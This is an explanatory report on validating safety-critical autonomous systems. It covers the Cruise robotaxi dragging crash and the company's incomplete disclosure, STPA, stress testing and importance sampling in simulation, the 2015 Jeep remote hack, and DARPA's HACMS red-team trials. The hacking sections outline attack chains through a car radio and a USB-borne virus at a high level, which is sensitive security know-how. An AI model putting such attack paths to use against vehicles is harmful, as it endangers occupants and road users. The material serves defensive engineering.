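Most of the evidence about the second crash comes from two investigations that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged their timelines and drew the engineering lessons that both firms had left out of their scope. Philip Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. He warns that Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted, and advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light.

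On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was waiting at a red light, next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

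Cruise's software had tracked the woman and the Nissan and predicted a path for each. It checked whether either path would cross the Cruise car's, but not whether the woman and the Nissan would collide. Within a second after the Nissan hit her, the software began to lose track of her. In the end it detected only that something was in the road ahead, and it commanded the car to brake a quarter of a second before the car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

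Exponent concluded that this collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman, but its own figures suggest otherwise. It calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the car hit her would have stopped it in time. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, which left about 2.1 seconds to react. A human driver would have struggled, since Exponent estimates that drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, but computers are supposed to react faster. The redacted pages may explain the discrepancy. Koopman adds that the car had accelerated for the entire 2.6 seconds the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

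### What the car did after the collision

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath it. Cruise had programmed it to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person and to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact.

The software located the impact from the object's last tracked position. But the lidars did not cover most of the space close to the car's body, where the woman was. They picked up only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and began to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped.

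The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. One of its cameras had her lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified them. Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel spin. The resulting mismatch between the wheel speeds triggered a safeguard against vehicle malfunctions, which stopped the car. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

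The pull-over was a safety feature meant to bring the car to what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Koopman objects to the name because such a stop is not guaranteed to be the least risky option. He suspects that Cruise wanted its cars out of the way quickly after months of criticism for blocking traffic and emergency vehicles. He thinks the car should have waited for its remote assistance staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

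### Disclosure, recall and penalties

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a group chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met federal and state regulators later that day. Cruise's representatives played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Poor internet connections probably spoiled the video in three meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of two written reports to NHTSA, the federal regulator. Journalists saw a shorter video without the dragging.

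The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise executives had focused on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact, and that the evidence did not show an intent to mislead regulators. The firm did not interview the regulators, and Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors.

The omission was also bad for safety. The Nissan driver largely caused the first impact, but the dragging exposed a fault in Cruise's design that every car with the same software shared. Cruise nevertheless kept its fleet running, and its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event". California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, after learning about the dragging from another agency. Cruise then paused its driving nationwide.

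NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing note of the federal investigation, reports that Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. The company said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was after hitting the woman. In 2024 California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. In November 2024, in a deal with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more lenient finding. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, cites a news report that the company had also paid the injured woman more than $8 million.

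The damage to the business went far beyond these sums. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24 per cent of its staff. By the time NHTSA closed its case in January 2025, the company had stopped operating.

### Whether Cruise could have found the fault

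Cruise's designers presumably knew that driving on after hitting a person could be dangerous, because they had the car make an emergency stop if the collision was frontal. But this protection depended on the software locating the impact correctly, and the sensors covered little of the space next to the car.

Testers could have found the fault on a track by placing a dummy in front of the car, lying down with one leg raised. They would also have needed to choose a suitable lane, because in a correctly mapped outermost lane the car might have wrongly recorded a side impact, classified its position as acceptable and stayed there. A tester who checked only whether the car moved would have marked that run as a pass.

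Neither investigation establishes whether Cruise's programme would have included such a test, because the company's safety processes were outside the scope of both. The staff's comments after the crash suggest it might not have. Quinn Emanuel recorded them calling it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an accident, and describing the scenario as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' opinions about what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

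More driving would have been a slow way to find the fault. Cruise's cars had covered over five million miles, but NHTSA counted only five collisions with pedestrians in the company's data. That is the sample for judging what the car does after hitting someone. Suppose the other four collisions had all happened first and ended well. By the formula for failure-free trials, they would have shown with 95 per cent confidence only that the car does the wrong thing in fewer than 53 per cent of such collisions.

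### Looking for unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for hazards of this kind, in which every component works as designed and the system still hurts someone. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram the system's human and software controllers, showing the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, they ask in which circumstances it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out what could cause the controller to do each of these things.

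Applied to Cruise's command to pull over after a collision, the four questions might give these answers:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The car stays in a fast lane, where other traffic may hit it, or blocks an ambulance |
| The software gives it | The car moves while a person is underneath it or in its path |
| The software gives it too early or too late | The car moves before its sensors or remote staff have located the injured person |
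| The software ends it too soon or continues it too long | The car keeps moving after a wheel spins or something resists its movement |

The second row describes the San Francisco crash. The analysts would next ask why the software might give the command with someone under the car. It might have the wrong position for the person, so the analysts would ask what the lidars can detect close to the bodywork. It might also lack any sensor reading that distinguishes a person under the car from an empty road. A wrong map would make an unnecessary move more likely. None of these causes requires a component to fail, so a method that lists only broken parts and their effects could miss them all.

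From that row, the analysts would write a safety requirement: after hitting anything that might be a person, the car must not move until its sensors or a remote operator confirms that nobody is underneath or in the way. The third row also shows a weakness in the role of the remote operator, who can take up to five seconds to connect and so cannot veto a movement that begins a twentieth of a second after the car stops.

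Hindsight makes this look easier than it would have been. The table covers one command, chosen because of how it went wrong, while an analysis of the whole car would produce a very long list. STPA does not estimate how likely each entry is. The first row also describes a real danger, which Cruise had been under public pressure to take seriously. A team that thought it far-fetched that a person would be under the car could have listed the second row but given it a low priority.

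Even so, the analysts could have reached the same row without imagining a Nissan throwing a pedestrian into the next lane. They could have considered a cyclist who falls in front of the car or, if the command is to set off, a child who crawls under it while it is parked. There was also a precedent, as the NTSB had reported in 2019 that the impact in Tempe pushed the woman under Uber's car, which carried her along.

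## Searching for rare failures in simulation

STPA can identify a dangerous command, but it does not show whether the finished software would ever give that command, or how often. Simulation can help answer both questions. A computer calculates how a vehicle and its surroundings move, feeds the resulting sensor readings or object positions to the driving software, and applies the software's commands to the simulated vehicle. Nobody gets hurt, and the computer can run many tests at once. But crashes are as rare in a realistic simulation of ordinary traffic as they are on the road, so almost every run is uneventful. Researchers have therefore developed ways to make simulations produce failures more often.

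The Stanford AI Lab lists three goals for this work: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Developers need examples of failures to repair the software, while regulators need a failure rate to decide whether it is safe enough. A search that produces a hundred crashes shows that they are possible in the simulator, but not how often they would happen.

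### Near-collisions between simulated aircraft

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. The established system, TCAS, follows rules written by engineers. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table, calculated in advance, that gives the expected penalty for each possible instruction in each situation, and it picks the instruction with the lowest penalty. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

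Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Likelihood matters because a tester can make almost any vehicle crash by having another one swerve into it at the last moment. In this experiment, a failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these become actual collisions.

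Each test started with two aircraft in positions likely to bring them close together. The starting positions and the pilots' ordinary manoeuvres came from a statistical model of American radar data. When ACAS X gave an instruction, the simulated pilots carried on as before for five seconds and then obeyed perfectly. The sensors made no errors. The search could therefore change only the manoeuvres the pilots made without instruction from ACAS X.

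Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices to increase a numerical reward. For a simulated encounter, the total reward was

G = Σ log p(x_t | s_t) + R if the encounter ended in a near-collision, or

G = Σ log p(x_t | s_t) − d if it did not.

Here x_t is what the pilots do at second t, s_t is the situation at that moment, and p is the radar-based model's probability density for that behaviour. R is a fixed bonus, and d is the smallest distance between the aircraft. Subtracting d lets the program learn from failed attempts, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by two miles. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the sequences that end in a near-collision, the one that is most likely under the model gets the highest reward.

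The prototype was a compiled program, and the researchers could not see its internal workings. They controlled the simulation by choosing the seeds of its random-number generator, since the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter. Their algorithm built a tree of seed sequences, mostly extending promising branches but sometimes trying less explored ones, and ran 2,000 simulations for each starting position.

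It found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions, while random simulation with the same computing time found none. In one case, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots reacted, so the aircraft that had been above was below the other when it began to climb. ACAS X then reversed its instructions, but too late. In other cases, a pilot initially manoeuvred against the instruction, or suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. The researchers considered these cases extremely unlikely. Sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots get earlier alerts about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out.

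With three aircraft, the search succeeded from 25 of 100 starting positions and exposed a design fault. ACAS X coordinated aircraft in pairs, so in rare cases each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then told all three to fly at the same vertical rate, and they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the fault and were working on it. The search found it without any knowledge of the design, though a new fault would have been stronger evidence for the method.

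Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that TCAS would have prevented, and 39 the other way round. Some of the 28 happened because ACAS X waits longer before alerting pilots. This reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Comparing software versions in the same way could show what an update has made worse, even if it is an improvement overall.

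None of these counts is a failure rate. The 18 per cent measures how often the search found a near-collision from starting positions that were already dangerous, and it may have missed near-collisions from the other 82. To compare the two systems' failure rates, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated nearly six million encounters. They estimated that a near-collision occurs in 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters when aircraft use ACAS X and in 2.2 when they use TCAS. An American standards body accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS in September 2018.

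Katz and colleagues report that engineers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight-management systems, cars and language models. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) extends it to ships.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate a small failure rate with far fewer runs than random simulation, which is known as the Monte Carlo method.

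In the first section's notation, the failure rate is the sum of p(x) × f(x), where p(x) is the probability of scenario x in ordinary use and f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester draws n scenarios from a different distribution, q(x), which makes failures more common, and calculates

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ f(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

The weight of a scenario x is p(x)/q(x). If the tester makes a scenario a thousand times more common, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every scenario in which the system can fail.

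Suppose a car crashes only when a van cuts in just as the vehicle ahead brakes hard, which happens on one trip in a million. As the first section showed, a tester needs about 96 failures to estimate a rate to within 20 per cent, which would take 96 million trips in random simulation. If the tester makes the scene occur on one trip in a thousand, 96,000 trips are enough. The unweighted crash rate would then be one in a thousand, so the tester weights each crash by 0.000001/0.001, or 0.001. This gives an estimate of 96 × 0.001/96,000, or one in a million.

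Suppose the car also crashes when a motorcycle passes between two lanes of traffic, which happens on four trips in a million. The true crash rate is then five in a million. The tester does not know about the motorcycle problem and has chosen a q under which this scene appears on only one trip in 100 million. In 96,000 trips, there is about one chance in a thousand that it appears. The tester will almost certainly report one crash in a million trips, a fifth of the true rate, and the 96 recorded crashes will make that figure look precise. If the motorcycle does appear, that single crash has a weight of 400 and raises the estimate to about 4,200 in a million, more than 800 times too high. The estimate would still be correct when averaged over endless repetitions of the study, but a tester normally runs it once.

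*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem "under-coverage". It can also arise when a program chooses q automatically. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three separate regions of failure, where one such program missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The researchers could see the error because they had calculated the correct answer from 100 million direct samples.

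### Trained traffic in Michigan

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan used a neural network to choose q for road traffic. They first built a simulation of ordinary traffic from large recordings of human driving. Ten times a second, each surrounding car changes lane or picks one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking, with probabilities taken from the recordings. This simulation was the baseline and supplied p.

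In the accelerated version, the surrounding cars still drive normally most of the time. At critical moments, a formula that estimates the immediate risk of a crash selects the most dangerous car and manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The network then sets the probability that the car makes that manoeuvre. The researchers know both this probability and the normal one, so they can calculate a weight for every crash.

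Training such a network is difficult because most moments of driving contain no information about crashes. The researchers therefore deleted the uncritical moments from the training data and joined up the rest. They first tested this on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight cars nearest the test car and was trained to cause as many crashes as possible. Only 0.7 per cent of the data remained after the deletion. A network trained on this remainder learned, for example, to use three cars to box in the test car, while one trained on all the data made no progress. For the main experiment, the researchers rewarded the network for making the estimated crash rate less variable, which is harder than causing crashes.

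In the basic test, the car drove 400 metres along a simulated two-lane highway. It crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million tests in ordinary traffic and in 3.21 of every thousand in the accelerated version. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the experiment's precision, as did the rates for each type of crash and the distribution of impact speeds.

The researchers then compared how many tests were needed with each version to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. It took about 190 million tests, or 47 million miles of driving, with ordinary traffic, and 91,000 tests, or about 23,000 miles, with trained traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in trained traffic, but the number of tests fell only by a factor of 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights, so a few heavily weighted ones could have a large effect on the estimate.

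| Test | Tests needed in ordinary traffic | Tests needed in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 |

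For the last two rows, the researchers drove a Lincoln MKZ with open-source driving software around two test tracks in Michigan. The surrounding cars existed only in the simulator, which sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio and received the Lincoln's position in return, so the Lincoln could "crash" without damage. This tested real steering, brakes and communication delays together with the software's decisions. But the software did not have to detect the other cars with its own sensors, and both the Tempe and the San Francisco crashes involved software that failed to classify or keep track of a person.

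The speed-ups on the tracks are also not comparable with those in simulation, because Feng and colleagues used simpler traffic models on the tracks. With the realistic model, even the accelerated method would have taken about 10,000 laps, which was too many for a university group. Nobody checked the result by driving 25 million laps in ordinary traffic, so the speed-up of about 2,000 times in simulation is better supported than the much larger ones from the tracks.

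The experiment also produced a misleading sampler. The researchers trained one version of the network on data that the network itself generated, a common approach in reinforcement learning. It caused more and more crashes during training, which looked like progress, but its weighted crash rate was too low. If such a network never tries a manoeuvre, it cannot learn that the manoeuvre leads to crashes. The researchers corrected this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule, under which the selected car made its dangerous manoeuvre one per cent of the time. They recognised the error because they had also run 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. A company testing a much safer car has the greatest need for importance sampling, but may be unable to run enough ordinary tests to check the results.

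### Whether a simulated failure is real

Commercial software fails less often than the relatively simple software in the Michigan experiment. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a self-driving truck made by Torc Robotics. Torc supported the research and employs three of the paper's authors. In the simulation, another vehicle merges in front of the truck, and the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position contains random errors.

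In 2,000 random simulations, which took 26 hours, the truck never hit the other vehicle. By the rule of three, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the collision rate is below one in 667. The researchers then tried two kinds of search. The first, adaptive stress testing, caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs once trained, at a computing cost of about two cents per collision. For the second, they trained a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, to produce sequences of position errors. After each round, they kept the most dangerous 30 per cent of the sequences and retrained the model on them. This method caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, at 52 cents each.

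The search that used less computation was not clearly better, because its collisions nearly all followed one pattern and required much less likely errors than the collisions the diffusion model found. A developer who fixed that pattern could easily overestimate how much safer the truck had become.

Warner and colleagues also asked whether the truck could have avoided the nine collisions. They counted four as unavoidable because preventing them would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, which the truck physically could not do. They attributed the other five to the planning software. This division is useful but not conclusive, because a truck can also make a collision unavoidable by reacting too late.

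A search that counts every crash as a success can spend much of its time on crashes from which developers learn nothing. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a search that separates valid failures from invalid ones, and reports up to 70 per cent more valid failures than a search that rewarded both. An otherwise realistic failure can also be of little use if it starts from an implausible situation. In one ACAS X encounter, Lee and colleagues could not tell how, or even whether, the aircraft could have reached their initial positions.

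Warner and colleagues drew the truck's position errors from a bell curve rather than from measurements of a real sensor. The curve represents the worst accuracy a safety specification would allow, with a typical error along the road of about 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. They reasoned that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But their model treats the error at each moment as independent of the last, whereas a badly calibrated sensor might place every vehicle 2 metres too far to the left for minutes at a time. Such a run of errors is almost impossible under the model, so a search for likely failures would tend to miss it. The researchers left the gap between simulation and reality for later work.

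### Checking the simulator

The most direct way to check a simulation is to repeat some of its tests with real equipment. In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart both in a fully virtual street and on rollers in a laboratory. In the laboratory, the cart often failed to recognise a car ahead and sometimes missed obstacles in its camera's blind spot. After a single false braking command, it could not speed up again until it had stopped completely. None of these problems had appeared in the virtual tests.

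But the laboratory was also artificial. The "car ahead" was a picture printed on a white panel, and the recognition software often classified the whole panel as a bed. That was a weakness in the software, but a cart would be unlikely to meet such a panel on a real road. The simulator for the virtual street ran slightly slower than real time, and its timing varied from run to run, so the same test could give different results. If a test failed before a software change and passed afterwards, the engineers could not assume that the change was responsible.

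The developers of ACAS X made a more extensive comparison. Katz and colleagues report that they flew 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft and used the data to correct and validate their simulation tools. The pilots had to stay well apart for safety, so the flights could not directly check the simulator in the near-collisions that mattered most. Nine months of ordinary flying with the system then showed that, even after extensive simulation, the developers needed to change the logic for traffic alerts and adjust how the system tracked other aircraft.

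Real tests can also correct a simulation while testing is under way. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a method that starts with a surrogate, a model that takes little compute and predicts where a system will fail, and updates it with each result from the system itself. The method retrains the surrogate when there are many results and reweights the surrogate's predictions when there are few. A poor initial surrogate still slows the process.

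Some developers now use a learned world model as the simulator. It is a neural network trained on recorded drives to predict what a vehicle's sensors will register next, given what the vehicle does. It can generate realistic camera images without anyone building each street by hand, which would help to test the recognition step that the Michigan track tests bypassed. But ordinary recordings contain very few crashes, so the network's predictions are least reliable in the situations a search is designed to reach. Some of the failures the search finds may therefore come from errors in the world model rather than in the driving software. For example, a cyclist who vanishes for half a second because the network generated the scene badly would produce a convincing crash. Importance sampling adds another difficulty because its weights depend on p, and a network that generates plausible streets may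 still get the frequency of rare events badly wrong.

### Scenarios that the model cannot generate

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate in simulation. Statistical methods can describe the uncertainty from running a limited number of tests, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops guarantees of this kind. These guarantees do not cover events that the simulator leaves out.

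Suppose a simulator without pedestrians gives a crash rate of one in 10 million trips. On real roads, a pedestrian steps in front of the car on one trip in 100,000, and the car fails to stop for one in twenty of them. That adds five crashes in 10 million trips, so the true rate is six times the estimate. Running more trips in the same simulator would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. The same limit applies when a company such as Waymo uses simulation to compare its software with a human driver.

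Feng and colleagues modelled surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road, and suggest that others could add conditions such as weather if they collected enough data. Their simulator could not have produced either the Tempe or the San Francisco crash, because both involved a pedestrian. To reproduce the San Francisco crash, it would also have needed the gaps in the lidars' view close to the bodywork, the error in the digital map, and a body that stays under the car after the impact and resists its movement. A search algorithm cannot add missing features to a simulator, but engineers could have identified these ones with an STPA like the one in the previous section.

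## Two hacking experiments: a Jeep in 2015 and an unmanned military helicopter

In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two American security researchers, sent commands over the mobile phone network to a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Traffic simulators do not normally include this kind of attack. Around the same time DARPA, the American military's research agency, was paying engineers to rebuild the software of a small drone and a full-sized helicopter so that such attacks would fail. Professional hackers attacked both aircraft before and after the rebuild, so the results also help to show what it means when a red team finds no vulnerabilities.

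### How the Jeep's radio led to its brakes

A modern car contains between 30 and 100 small computers called control units, each responsible for a function such as braking, steering or locking the doors. They exchange messages over shared networks of wiring. The Jeep had two of these networks, one mainly for driving and one mainly for comfort features such as heated seats. Its radio, a touch-screen unit with its own phone connection, was attached to both. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, point out that the layout did not keep critical units such as the steering on a separate network.

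The attack followed a chain of components, each of which accepted input from the one before. According to CERT/CC, an American centre that publishes software vulnerabilities, some of these radios ran services that other devices on the Sprint phone network could reach. The radio's main processor could not send messages to the control units itself, but it could load altered software onto a second chip that did. The control units then acted on the chip's messages as they would on messages from any other part of the car.

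During the journalist's drive, Miller and Valasek controlled the air conditioning, radio and windshield wipers, then disabled the transmission, so the car slowed to a crawl on the highway. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reports that they later shut down the brakes and that the Jeep ended up in a ditch. Their paper also covers the door locks, engine and steering. They could control the steering because the Jeep could park itself, so its steering unit had to act on messages from the network.

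Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles with the same kinds of radio and had the phone company close the open connection. The recall notice reproduced in *NHTSA Recall #15V461000* warns that closing the connection left other ways in and may not have covered every vehicle. The vehicles needed a software update, which owners could install from a USB stick or get from a dealer. Chrysler's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that, two years later, 98.6 per cent of the vehicles had received the remedy.

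### Why safety testing missed the path

Most safety testing looks for random failures. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report of the engineers who rebuilt DARPA's aircraft, observes that developers of such software could once safely assume that failures were random and independent. No part of the Jeep had to fail for the attack to work, because the danger was a valid command sent from the wrong place. A tester could have confirmed that the radio worked, that the parking system turned the wheel on command and that the brake unit obeyed its messages, and all three would have passed.

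Accident records could not have revealed the attack path either. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into the recall, it listed no complaints, crashes or injuries, and its only report of the problem was the researchers' demonstration.

In 2010, researchers at two American universities controlled a car's brakes and engine by sending messages on its internal network. Critics replied that an attacker with the close physical access this required could just as easily cut a cable. The same researchers broke into a car remotely the following year, but when Valasek and Miller attacked a Ford and a Toyota through a wired connection, manufacturers again objected that the attackers had needed to be in the car. Valasek and Miller bought the Jeep partly to answer this objection.

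They had found it by reviewing designs. In 2014 they gathered data on the internal layout of a large number of vehicles, looking for those with many wireless entry points, a simple network and computer control over physical functions. The Jeep was one of three that stood out. A manufacturer could have made the same comparison, and an STPA of the steering command would have raised the similar question of which components can send it. Chrysler told Autoblog (2015) that it routinely monitored and tested the information systems of all its products to remove vulnerabilities. Either those tests missed this path or they didn't lead anyone to close it. UN Regulation 155, covered in a later section, now requires manufacturers in many countries to look for such paths.

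One successful attack does not show everything an attacker could do. A year later, Miller and Valasek sent the same Jeep false messages that overrode the correct ones. Fowler (2016) reports that they could now make it turn sharply at speed on a country road. They could previously only cut the transmission or use the brakes at low speed, according to Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016). The article also reports that the car did not have the security update and that the new attack would be very hard to carry out in practice.

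### DARPA's programme and the idea of proof

DARPA had given Valasek and Miller a grant in 2012 to build tools for car-security research. In the same year it started High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of about five years to find out whether mathematics could keep such attackers out. Its engineers used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. Such a proof covers every input that satisfies the assumptions, including inputs an attacker might invent that no tester has tried.

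A computer can sometimes check every case when the description is small and exact. The programme's red team used a checking program from Oxford University that went through all 1.2 trillion states of one model in five hours, on 64 networked machines. That is slightly more than the number of street scenes in the first section's example. But the model described a short algorithm for sharing a resource between programs, and each state took about five bytes.

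According to Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) in *The HACMS program*, the engineers assumed an attacker who had no physical access to the vehicle but knew everything about it, including the source code. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because one person could use them against many vehicles at once.

Researchers first tried their methods on an open-source quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but usually carries a safety pilot. Each aircraft had a mission computer, which handled the radio link and the camera, and a flight computer, which controlled the aircraft's movements.

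### Keeping components apart

The design of the mission computers depended on seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. A microkernel is a very small kernel, and the rest of the system runs outside it in separate components. In seL4, a component can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a "capability" for it, which is a reference with a set of rights, such as the right to read. The kernel manages the capabilities, so a component cannot write new ones for itself.

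The kernel's developers proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code always behave as specified. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, their article about the programme, summarises further proofs that build on this one. These show that, however the system runs, no component can gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it or change data that the policy does not allow it to change. With a stricter configuration, a component also cannot read another's data without permission.

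The quadcopter's camera software ran on Linux, a large general-purpose operating system that the engineers expected to have flaws. They put Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 treated as one more component. Another component held the encryption keys for the radio link, and every message from the ground or the camera had to pass through it to reach the flight computer. The camera software could send this component messages but could not access its memory. An attacker who took over the camera could therefore ruin the pictures but could not read the keys or control the motors. The Jeep's radio was in a similar position, between a vulnerable outside connection and the vehicle's controls, but the Jeep had no equally strict barrier between the two.

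Proving software correct takes a lot of work. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct, not counting nine more spent improving the tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long.

### Rebuilding the helicopter in stages

Verifying all of the Little Bird's software was impractical. Its mission software was a single application of about 87,000 lines of C++, running on Linux. Verifying that much code at the rate of the seL4 proof would have taken about 96 person-years. This estimate is crude, because some kinds of program are much easier to verify than others, but it explains why the engineers set out to make most of the code harmless instead.

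The engineers began by running the old application, unchanged, in one virtual machine on top of seL4. This did not improve security, because an attacker who got into the application still controlled all of it. But they could then split it into several virtual machines with limited communication channels between them, and replace the most critical of these with new code that ran directly on seL4. The camera control and the data recorder stayed in Linux. Partly because of what the red team had found at the start, the engineers also added a component that checked whether a command came from an authenticated ground station.

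They wrote most of the new code in Ivory, a programming language designed to rule out common memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list. They changed the flight computer less, keeping its commercial operating system and the old C code for its innermost control loop. Boeing rewrote the waypoint control and the code that exchanges data with other equipment. Rockwell Collins argues that an attacker could reach the inner loop only through the parts Boeing rewrote.

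The finished mission computer also had a geofence, which used position and speed to check whether the helicopter was about to leave a permitted rectangle. If so, the geofence made the helicopter circle inside the rectangle, whatever the other software had commanded. Engineers call this runtime assurance, in which a simple, well-checked monitor overrides a complex controller when the system is about to leave a safe region.

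### The red team's trials

Draper Laboratory led the red team, and the security company Assured Information Security did most of the attacking. The team had the documents and source code throughout. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that red team members also sat in on design meetings.

| Stage | Time and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks, with documents and source code | Serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The team took over the quadcopter in flight and could have crashed or diverted the Little Bird |
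| Rebuilt quadcopter, after 16 months | Six weeks, same information, wireless attacks only | No break-in |
| Quadcopter and Little Bird running seL4 | Six weeks, same information, plus administrator control of a Linux partition | No remote break-in and no escape from the partition |
| Final assessment of air and ground vehicles | Continued access to designs and code | Some vulnerabilities remained, including a breach of a geofence |

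The third trial was much harder for the defenders because the team was given control of the Linux partition, to test what an attacker could do after breaking into the weakest component. In one test, the team attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera software without affecting the flight.

A public demonstration in April 2017 compared two versions of the quadcopter's software. With an unverified version that contained a security flaw, the attackers reached the encryption keys from the camera's virtual machine, replaced them and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". With the verified version, they could see only blank memory outside the virtual machine. They overloaded the virtual machine until Linux crashed, which cut off their own access. The operator restarted the camera software over the secure radio link within seconds.

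### The flight in February 2017

On 9 February 2017, the Little Bird took off from Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, so that the red team could attack it in flight. The team had prepared a small device that looked like a maintenance worker's USB stick and carried a virus. Once plugged into the data recorder's socket, it sent repeated commands to fold the camera away. With the original software, the virus spread from the data recorder and the camera folded. The new software confined the virus to the data recorder's partition, so it could not reach the camera or the flight controls.

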